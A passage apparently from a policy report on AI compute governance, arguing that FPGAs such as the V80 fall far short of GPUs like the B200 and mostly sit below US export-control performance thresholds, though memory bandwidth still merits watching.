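The performance gap also means that a policy to track or restrict AI chips can mostly leave FPGAs aside. Matching the 8-bit arithmetic of one B200 would take 180 V80 cards, costing about $1.7 million. The US export rule for advanced AI chips covers FPGAs as well as GPUs and ASICs, and scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 scores 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800. The V80 scores 200 at the 250 MHz of the language-model design, and even at four times that clock speed it would stay below 1,600, the lowest score at which the rule can apply. An older US rule restricts FPGAs with more than 700 input and output pins or with serial links that total at least 500 gigabits per second, which includes many data-centre models regardless of their value for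 AI. A limit based on performance has the advantage of automatically covering any future FPGA with enough hard blocks to compete with a GPU. Regulators should still watch memory bandwidth, because about ten V80s, costing $95,000, can match a B200's bandwidth when generating text for a single user.
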